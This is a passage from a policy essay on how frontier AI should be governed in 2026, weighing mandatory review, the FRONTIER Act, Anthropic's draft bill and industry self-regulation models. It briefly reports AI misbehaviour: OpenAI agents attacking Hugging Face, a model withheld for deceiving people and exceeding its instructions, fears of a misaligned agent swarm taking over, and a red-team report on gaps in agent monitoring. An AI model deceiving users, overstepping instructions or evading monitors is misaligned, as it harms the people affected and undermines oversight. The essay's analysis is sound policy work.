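The evidence of danger is stronger for Mythos, whose discoveries outsiders could check, than for GPT-6.1 Astra, about which OpenAI published little. Some people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to attract attention. Jackson expected this accusation and answered that many people who work on AI sincerely believe in the risks, and that investors had begun to react badly to talk of unsafe models. The evidence of feasibility is weaker, because a company that delays its own model chooses when to start and end the delay, which it could not do if an agency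 imposed it.

Lyons could also accept that Mythos was dangerous and that Anthropic could afford to restrict it, since his case depends on both points. They refute the view that the danger was imaginary, but they don't show that a government reviewer would have handled it better.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Both companies whose restraint started the argument have asked for federal rules, and Amodei has asked for more over time. Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025, including California's SB 53. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, that a law written before the risks were clear might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Under transparency laws, companies would first disclose their tests and incidents, and legislators could then use that evidence to write more precise rules.

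By June, Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and the automation of AI research. If a model fell short, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Amodei compared this with the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but those rules differ. Drugs and aircraft designs need approval in advance, while American carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator can order a recall.

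In September, Amodei turned from release to the speed of development. He did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet. In the first of his plan's three steps, each company would give outside safety testers, called *embedded evaluators*, access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

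The November essay, published with Anthropic's training delay, proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Their models and practices must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.
5. The law must help to pace progress at the frontier more generally.

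Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards this framework, which he hopes to formalise. He thus treats restraint as a trial run for a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

OpenAI set out its own position in a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed the blueprint and identified its most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably makes compliance a condition of selling to the government. None of these includes a power to stop a public release. The institute's main criticism is that the requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet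 exist. Karpf reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably to Amodei's September plan.

### Whether such requests serve the companies

Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. A law requiring the tests and audits Anthropic already performs would cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic. He is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it, and that they are backed by heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works among Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that if the company's funders pay a matching salary, the evaluator will depend on them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing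 of Enron before Enron collapsed.

This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and it partly supports Amodei's request that governments require evaluators at other companies. Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had called in June for a power to block releases.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In a post on 7 December he also described his work on legislation, which 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers in detail. He said that all the large companies had hated California's SB 1047 in 2024, and that he had expected a veto unless at least one of them was neutral. He drafted alternative structures for the bill and called the governor, who vetoed it anyway. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in five other states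 and helped to pass the Illinois law.

The proposals also exempt most of the small competitors that a self-interested incumbent might want to burden. ARI would cover developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing for frontier training or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the main federal bill, defends it on the same ground in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A challenger that grows large enough to cross the thresholds loses this protection, but the exemption still makes it harder to argue that the rules exist mainly to keep start-ups out.

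### What advocates would mandate

ARI's letter gives one of the more detailed designs. Reviewers would test at least for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and might also test for risks such as deception and self-replication. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would supply technical expertise until Congress created a dedicated agency. In the meantime, the government would award federal contracts only to developers whose models had passed. To guard against abuse by officials, reviewers would step aside if their agency was in litigation or a contract dispute with the developer, and Congress's auditors could inspect the programme.

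Just Security proposes letting a regulator test a model and pause its deployment if the model crossed a defined threshold of harm. The regulator would act only when the developer wanted to release the model broadly, so as to leave research free. This power would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. ARI calls checks before release "necessary but insufficient" for a related reason: unauthorised users gained access to Mythos even though Anthropic had not released it generally. ARI would add a duty to report incidents whether or not a model is public.

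In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create full mandatory review, but Congress has not passed it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers who use more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

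### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill on frontier AI is less strict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of a June discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little.

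The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also follow a published safety framework and be audited annually. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must hire an independent verification organisation. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, which would continually assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

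An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The risk must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. The developer can challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary must justify it, and then in court. A violation costs up to $10 million a day.

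This resembles an emergency brake more than a licence. The developer does not need approval before release, and the evaluator cannot block anything itself. The bill therefore falls slightly short of mandatory review, although it also covers internal use, which a check at release would not.

Under this law, OpenAI would probably still have decided whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company withheld the model because it deceived people and exceeded its instructions, and did not publicly suggest that it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties. An evaluator might have judged OpenAI's safeguards inadequate, but the Secretary might have had no ground for an order if the company had chosen to release the model. Anyone who shares Jackson's view of that episode would need a stricter law.

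By December the bill had made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, and their leaders have called for AI legislation, though Stanton expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

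### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. The draft and the FRONTIER Act set similar standards for the harm that would justify blocking a model, and both give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bills differ mainly in who can act on such a report and how freely they can do so.

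| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Federal standards | Commerce can set them by rule | Commerce cannot set them for evaluators or for model safety |
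| State law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI safety | Does the same, and also bars state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee | Discussion text, which Anthropic has promised to revise |

Safety advocates attacked the draft almost at once, and Hashim (2026) collects their objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.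 Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim adds that only Congress could strengthen the rules later, which is a serious weakness if AI advances as quickly as Anthropic expects. He also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

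The draft would have protected every frontier developer from the government, which complicates the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to burden its rivals. Hashim suggests that the company was reacting to its treatment by the Trump administration. He quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears government action against itself more than it fears a government too weak to act against everyone. Whatever its motive, Anthropic had shown the most conspicuous restraint of any lab, yet it circulated a draft with a weaker power to block models than its chief executive had called for in June.

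Anthropic first defended the policies but conceded that some of the wording was flawed. Its spokesperson told Politico that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, called the text a translation of the company's June framework that left out some of what the company wanted, and said the passage on state law was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that by circulating a bill, a company reveals what it is willing to accept.

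Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders spoke sensibly about legislation but that people must now judge the company by its actions. Amodei then distanced himself further from the text in his post of 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said some congressional offices had asked for the text and his team had gone beyond its task. He had not read it. He accepted responsibility for its mistakes, including an overly broad passage on state law, and said it was not even a first draft of a full bill. That description is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the text.

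Amodei also promised to lobby personally for strong AI laws in the coming months. Some readers of the post were not reassured. 凤凰网 reports that one asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law. Jackson had made much the same objection to OpenAI's control over its own releases.

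## The case for industry standards backed by government

A third position is that the labs' restraint in 2026 is something to build on. Anthropic and OpenAI found dangers in their own models and acted on them, which suggests that a lab can do this competently. But each company applied a standard it had written itself, and nothing obliged Google, Meta or SpaceXAI to do the same. Supporters of this position want common standards for the industry, outside checks that companies meet them, and enough government backing that no company can opt out. They disagree mostly about how soon the government should get involved.

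### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026). He wants the United States to set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers fund. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerages under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

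The new body would use thresholds on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, to decide which models count as frontier models. A lab with such a model would share it up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and perhaps for signs of deception. It would update the tests about once a quarter at first. The labs would help design the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

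Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", review by an industry-funded body would become mandatory, and a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The rule could cover foreign and open-weight models, but models below the thresholds would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

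The comparison with FINRA fits that second stage much better than the first. The law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's main rules and can overturn its penalties. In Hassabis's first stage, a lab that did not want its model tested could release it untested. He does not specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when, so the voluntary stage could last a long time.

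According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Amodei would skip the voluntary stage and wants a government agency that can block releases from its first day. Hassabis has a reasonable case for starting with that stage, because a compulsory test with a badly chosen pass mark could keep harmless models off the market and let dangerous ones through. But the voluntary stage would give the least protection against the companies that most need checking.

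Funding is another difficulty. Hassabis expects industry to pay most of the cost, which would be high because the body would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms, whereas an AI body would depend on perhaps half a dozen firms whose products it would be judging. Hassabis would put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, which should help somewhat.

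The idea quickly found support. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described encouraging talks with the administration and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Three days after he published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, noted the momentum but asked whether the idea was any good. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, citing CNN. The talks grew out of Hassabis's essay and began before that month's alarm about safety. Such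 talks are not binding, and a company can leave them without penalty.

### Evaluators inside the company

A body that sees a model for 30 days before release learns little about what the company did with it earlier. Embedded evaluators could fill some of this gap because they are present throughout. Amodei wants them to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Well before a model is finished, for example, an evaluator might notice that a team had skipped a test that the company's own safety framework requires.

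Anthropic chose to let outside evaluators in and can presumably end the arrangement. A rival that refuses outside evaluation risks only its reputation. The FRONTIER Act would legally require the largest developers to accept it. Rubio-Licht cites a Politico report that OpenAI backed the bill in September.

Access alone may not achieve much. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Telling outsiders about failed checks would also partly address Karpf's worry that evaluators will grow too close to their hosts, since it would be harder for a friendly evaluator to keep a failure quiet.

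Elon Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive to find faults. But they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, and a developer might not want to show them an unreleased model.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord that six companies signed in September is the only one of these arrangements that the president also signed. Mark Zuckerberg was its main author. Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026) reports that he thought of it after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump. AFP counted fewer than 400 words and four substantive points in the accord (*What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). Companies are to have "robust internal controls" in areas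 such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee are to oversee this work.

The accord has no penalties, and at first it had no dates. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though they attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, and the text sets no consequence for staying out. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that broke its word, but he also thought that nobody could just ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. A week before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them.

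Trump's AI task force has since added some detail. In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six signatories, and the White House published deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the boards is softer: a company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

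The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors' work itself has no deadline. The standards are also internal, so six auditors might check six different sets of promises, and a company could pass because it had promised little. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) raised a similar concern about the June executive order. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes for American business and so has good reason to favour them, but it argued that accountability usually requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation as well as a willingness to be reviewed.

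| Arrangement | What binds a company | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | Nothing | It can release the model anyway |
| Hassabis's body, later stage | A legal requirement that does not yet exist | It cannot deploy the model in the US |
| Talks on an industry body | Nothing | It leaves the talks |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The company's own promise | It may lose some trust |
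| Outside evaluators under the FRONTIER Act | Federal law, if Congress passes the bill | It faces fines of up to $10 million a day |
| White House accord | A signature with no legal force | The accord states no penalty |

The administration can punish a company it is unhappy with. It used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and in August it reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A company deciding whether to cooperate therefore has reason to fear punishment but can't know in advance exactly what the government expects. This kind of government backing may encourage companies to please officials more than to meet a standard.

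### Enforced self-regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stricter version of the middle position in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under *enforced self-regulation*, as they called it, each company writes its own rules, because it knows its business best. A regulator must approve the rules and sends them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff monitor daily conduct and report breaches, and the regulator checks their work. Violating the approved rules is against the law. Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to rely mainly on persuasion, which they thought would work better if companies knew they could be fined and eventually lose their licence.

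California's SB 53 includes enforcement but not approval, and the White House accord has neither. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to providing both, through its licensed evaluators and the Secretary of Commerce's emergency powers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Of the older schemes whose results have been measured, Responsible Care looks most like the White House accord. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies in the United States faced public anger and the prospect of new laws. In 1988 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety, and reported on their own progress. For the first decade, the association did not require outside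 verification of these reports or expel members for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. This let them separate any improvement by members relative to similar plants from the fall in pollution across the industry.

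The companies that joined already tended to pollute more than their peers. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expense to others.

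Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparing members with non-members cannot fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between the two groups. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for that choice in a 2013 paper on plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme, but in a companion paper they found that it reduced accidents by about 69%.

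The two results may be compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and get less attention. If the same holds for AI, voluntary standards might protect model weights fairly well, since theft would seriously harm the developer, but do less about misuse that harms people outside the company.

The EPA regulated both members and non-members throughout, and the law required the emissions reports that made these studies possible. But no regulator enforced the Responsible Care codes. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, after the period King and Lenox studied. The White House accord includes an outside auditor from the start, so it is stronger in that respect than early Responsible Care, but it has no more power to punish violations.

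### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Responsible Care was one programme in one industry. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines more generally which companies follow through on promises to police themselves. It covers US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these had used an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Short and Toffel treated using the policy as a commitment to self-regulation and examined whether the facilities' compliance then improved.

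Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

These findings support the middle position, but they also suggest that the way government backs a standard matters. Frequent inspection helped, while an explicit threat seemed to produce promises that companies made mainly to escape trouble. The Trump administration has taken nearly the opposite approach, issuing warnings but conducting no regular inspections of AI labs. The result on past behaviour also makes it harder to generalise from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the developers with the worst records would be the least likely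 to keep a voluntary standard. However, Short and Toffel studied factories under a mature law with settled ways to measure a violation, both of which frontier AI lacks.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry is better evidence that companies can police one another. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. INPO inspects each plant, normally about every two years, with a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. It grades the plants and discusses the grades with the companies' chief executives, but does not publish them.

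Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident, at any plant, could end the industry. A well-run company therefore had a direct interest in how the worst-run one operated, and executives who received a poor grade had to face their peers.

Reactor performance improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. The gains cannot all be credited to INPO. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after the accident, and since every operator joined INPO, there is no group of non-members to compare with its members. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012)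 found that deregulation and mergers from the late 1990s were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance.

A regulator that could close plants backed INPO throughout. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this mattered. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the company had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership, so refusing to join would have been costly.

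Even the two bodies together missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Like the nuclear operators, AI labs are few, and a disaster at one would bring trouble for all. The attack on Hugging Face has already increased the pressure on OpenAI's competitors. But in the 1980s most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share what they knew without losing customers to one another. AI labs sell similar products to the same customers, and no American agency can order one of them to close.

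### Video game ratings

The video game industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 under an explicit threat of law. After US Senate hearings in December 1993 on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl proposed a federal commission on ratings, which the industry could avoid by setting up an acceptable system of its own. The board rates games by age and can fine a publisher up to $1 million for concealing content. No federal law requires ratings, but console makers do, and most large shops will not stock an unrated game, so a publisher that refuses to get a rating loses much of its market.

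For some years shops largely ignored the age limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without their parents to buy games rated M, for players aged 17 and over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded. The share fell to 42% in 2006 and 13% in 2010, and was still 13% in 2012. That year the children succeeded more often with other products that carried voluntary age labels. They bought tickets for restricted films in 24% of attempts, restricted DVDs in 30% and music with explicit lyrics in 47%.

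The ESRB had existed for six years when the FTC recorded the 85% figure, so a rating system and the original threat were clearly not enough to change what shops did. The improvement came while a federal agency was measuring and publishing the results and several states were trying to ban such sales. Courts kept striking down the bans, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that California's ban violated the right to free speech. That removed most of the legal threat, yet the 2012 figure was no worse. Shops had presumably trained their staff and changed their tills by then, and had little to gain from reversing those changes.

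Voluntary standards can thus outlast the threat that produced them, at least when companies lose little by complying. A shop that turns away a fifteen-year-old loses one sale, whereas a developer that holds back a frontier model may lose its lead. The FTC also had an unusually simple way to check compliance. Nobody has an equivalent for frontier AI, and a standards body would have to develop one before its auditors could tell a careful company from one that had only filled in the forms.

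## What a few cases of restraint can prove

Calling a law on frontier models unnecessary because of the events of 2026 means generalizing from two companies to every developer the law would cover. How well those events support that generalization depends on how likely they would have been if most other developers were careless.

The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind. *Bayes' rule* gives the size of the change for any other ratio, and is simplest in terms of odds:

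odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and 75% gives odds of 3 to 1.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose someone is undecided between two hypotheses. The first is that developers in general would hold back a model they found dangerous. The second is that only two unusually cautious firms would reliably do so. The public then learns that two models have been withheld. For illustration, suppose the probability of seeing two such announcements is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second.

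The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. If the odds were even to begin with, they become 1.29 to 1, so the probability of general restraint rises from 50% to about 56%. A sceptic who began at 20% would move to about 24%.

The change is small because both hypotheses predict that cautious firms will act cautiously. They differ about Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and others, and announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI contain little information about those companies. A reader who cut the 0.7 to 0.35 would raise the final figure to 72%, but would have to believe that two cautious firms would probably not have made two such announcements in a year when their models were advancing so fast.

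Better evidence would be an independent audit that identified every dangerous model built over some period and found that the developers had withheld all of them. Suppose there were ten such models, and each had a 0.95 chance of being withheld under general restraint and a 0.6 chance if only the two cautious firms were reliable. (The second figure is fairly high because those two firms would have built many of the ten.) The chance that all ten would be withheld is 0.95^10, or about 0.599, under the first hypothesis and 0.6^10, or about 0.006, under the second. The ratio is about 99 to 1, enough to move someone from 50% to 99% confidence in general restraint.

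Such a list could also count against general restraint. Each withheld model multiplies the odds that restraint is general by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, while each released model multiplies them by 0.05/0.4, or 1/8.

| Models withheld, out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability of general restraint, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 99% |
| 9 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 7 | 0.05 | 5% |

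Two releases in ten decisions would be enough to make general restraint the less likely hypothesis. The calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, so the list would need to include many developers, because ten good decisions by one company would mainly be evidence about that company.

### Dangerous models that nobody announces

Nobody has a full list of the dangerous models that labs have built, and announcements are a poor substitute because of a *selection effect*, meaning that the cases people see differ systematically from the ones they don't. A company that withholds a model has some reason to explain itself, since its customers may be waiting and the decision may reflect well on it. A company that releases a dangerous model has no reason to call it dangerous, and if it never ran the relevant test, it may not know that the model is dangerous.

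Suppose developers built twenty dangerous models in a year, withheld and announced four, and released the other sixteen without comment. The public would know of only the four that were withheld, so restraint would look universal even though developers had released most of the dangerous models. Nobody knows how many dangerous models there were in 2026, so nobody can work out what share of them developers withheld. Companies also set their own thresholds for danger. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out its "Critical" level for Astra, but a company with a laxer threshold might not have counted the same model as dangerous.

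The firms in the sample are unusual too. A lab can find that its model fails a safety standard only if it has one and tests the model against it, and labs that publish the results are probably more cautious than average. If another lab reports no failures, its models may be safe, or it may not have looked hard enough. Even a lab that looks can miss things. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, described gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents.

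Selection can also hide restraint. Developers usually publish a system card, a detailed report on a model's abilities and safety tests, when they release the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available, so if Anthropic had quietly dropped an earlier model, the public might not know. The card also discloses that Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely on 24 February. This was its first such check, and outsiders would not otherwise have known about it. If labs often take such steps without announcing them, the public record understates their caution.

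Some dangerous releases also come to light. British government testers reported worrying behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, and Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. But people find such problems only if they look for them, and outsiders presumably look hardest at the best-known models.

Without a full list of cases, the known ones should change people's views less, whichever side they support. The gaps are not evidence that other developers have been reckless. California's SB 53 will fill in part of the list by requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, though the developers assess the risks themselves. A purely voluntary system can hardly produce the evidence needed to show that it works, because the least cautious developers can decline to take part.

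### Other reasons to hold a model back

The inference also assumes that the labs held their models back because of the danger. A company that withheld a model only because it could not afford to run it might release an equally dangerous one once it could afford to.

The most concrete alternative explanation for Anthropic's restraint with Mythos is a shortage of computing power. A draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as very expensive to run and said Anthropic was working to make it more efficient before any general release. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told investors the delay was due to computing constraints. OpenAI was a direct competitor and had an interest in saying so, but some officials shared the suspicion. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*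 reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, and others believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

An Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was the problem in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026): "Compute is not a constraint." But the spokesperson was responding to a report about adding more organisations to the restricted programme, and a company could have enough capacity for 120 organisations but too little for the general public.

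The terms of access are better evidence for the safety motive. Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. A company short of chips would have reason to ration a model, but no obvious reason to control what customers did with it. Anthropic could also have handled a shortage by raising the price or capping usage, and in March it had already tightened subscribers' limits at busy times.

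The June release fits both explanations. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). New computing capacity might also have become available in those nine weeks. Cost may well have made the April decision easier, but it does not explain the restrictions on use. It is an even weaker explanation for OpenAI's pause in August, because the new monitoring used a good deal of extra computing power.

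Publicity is harder to rule out, because announcing that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Altman has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ granted that the Mythos restriction might be good public relations but found "plenty of substance" behind the caution. The patches for the flaws that Mythos found support that judgement. Publicity is also a weak explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, since few companies would advertise a flagship product by admitting that it deceives people.

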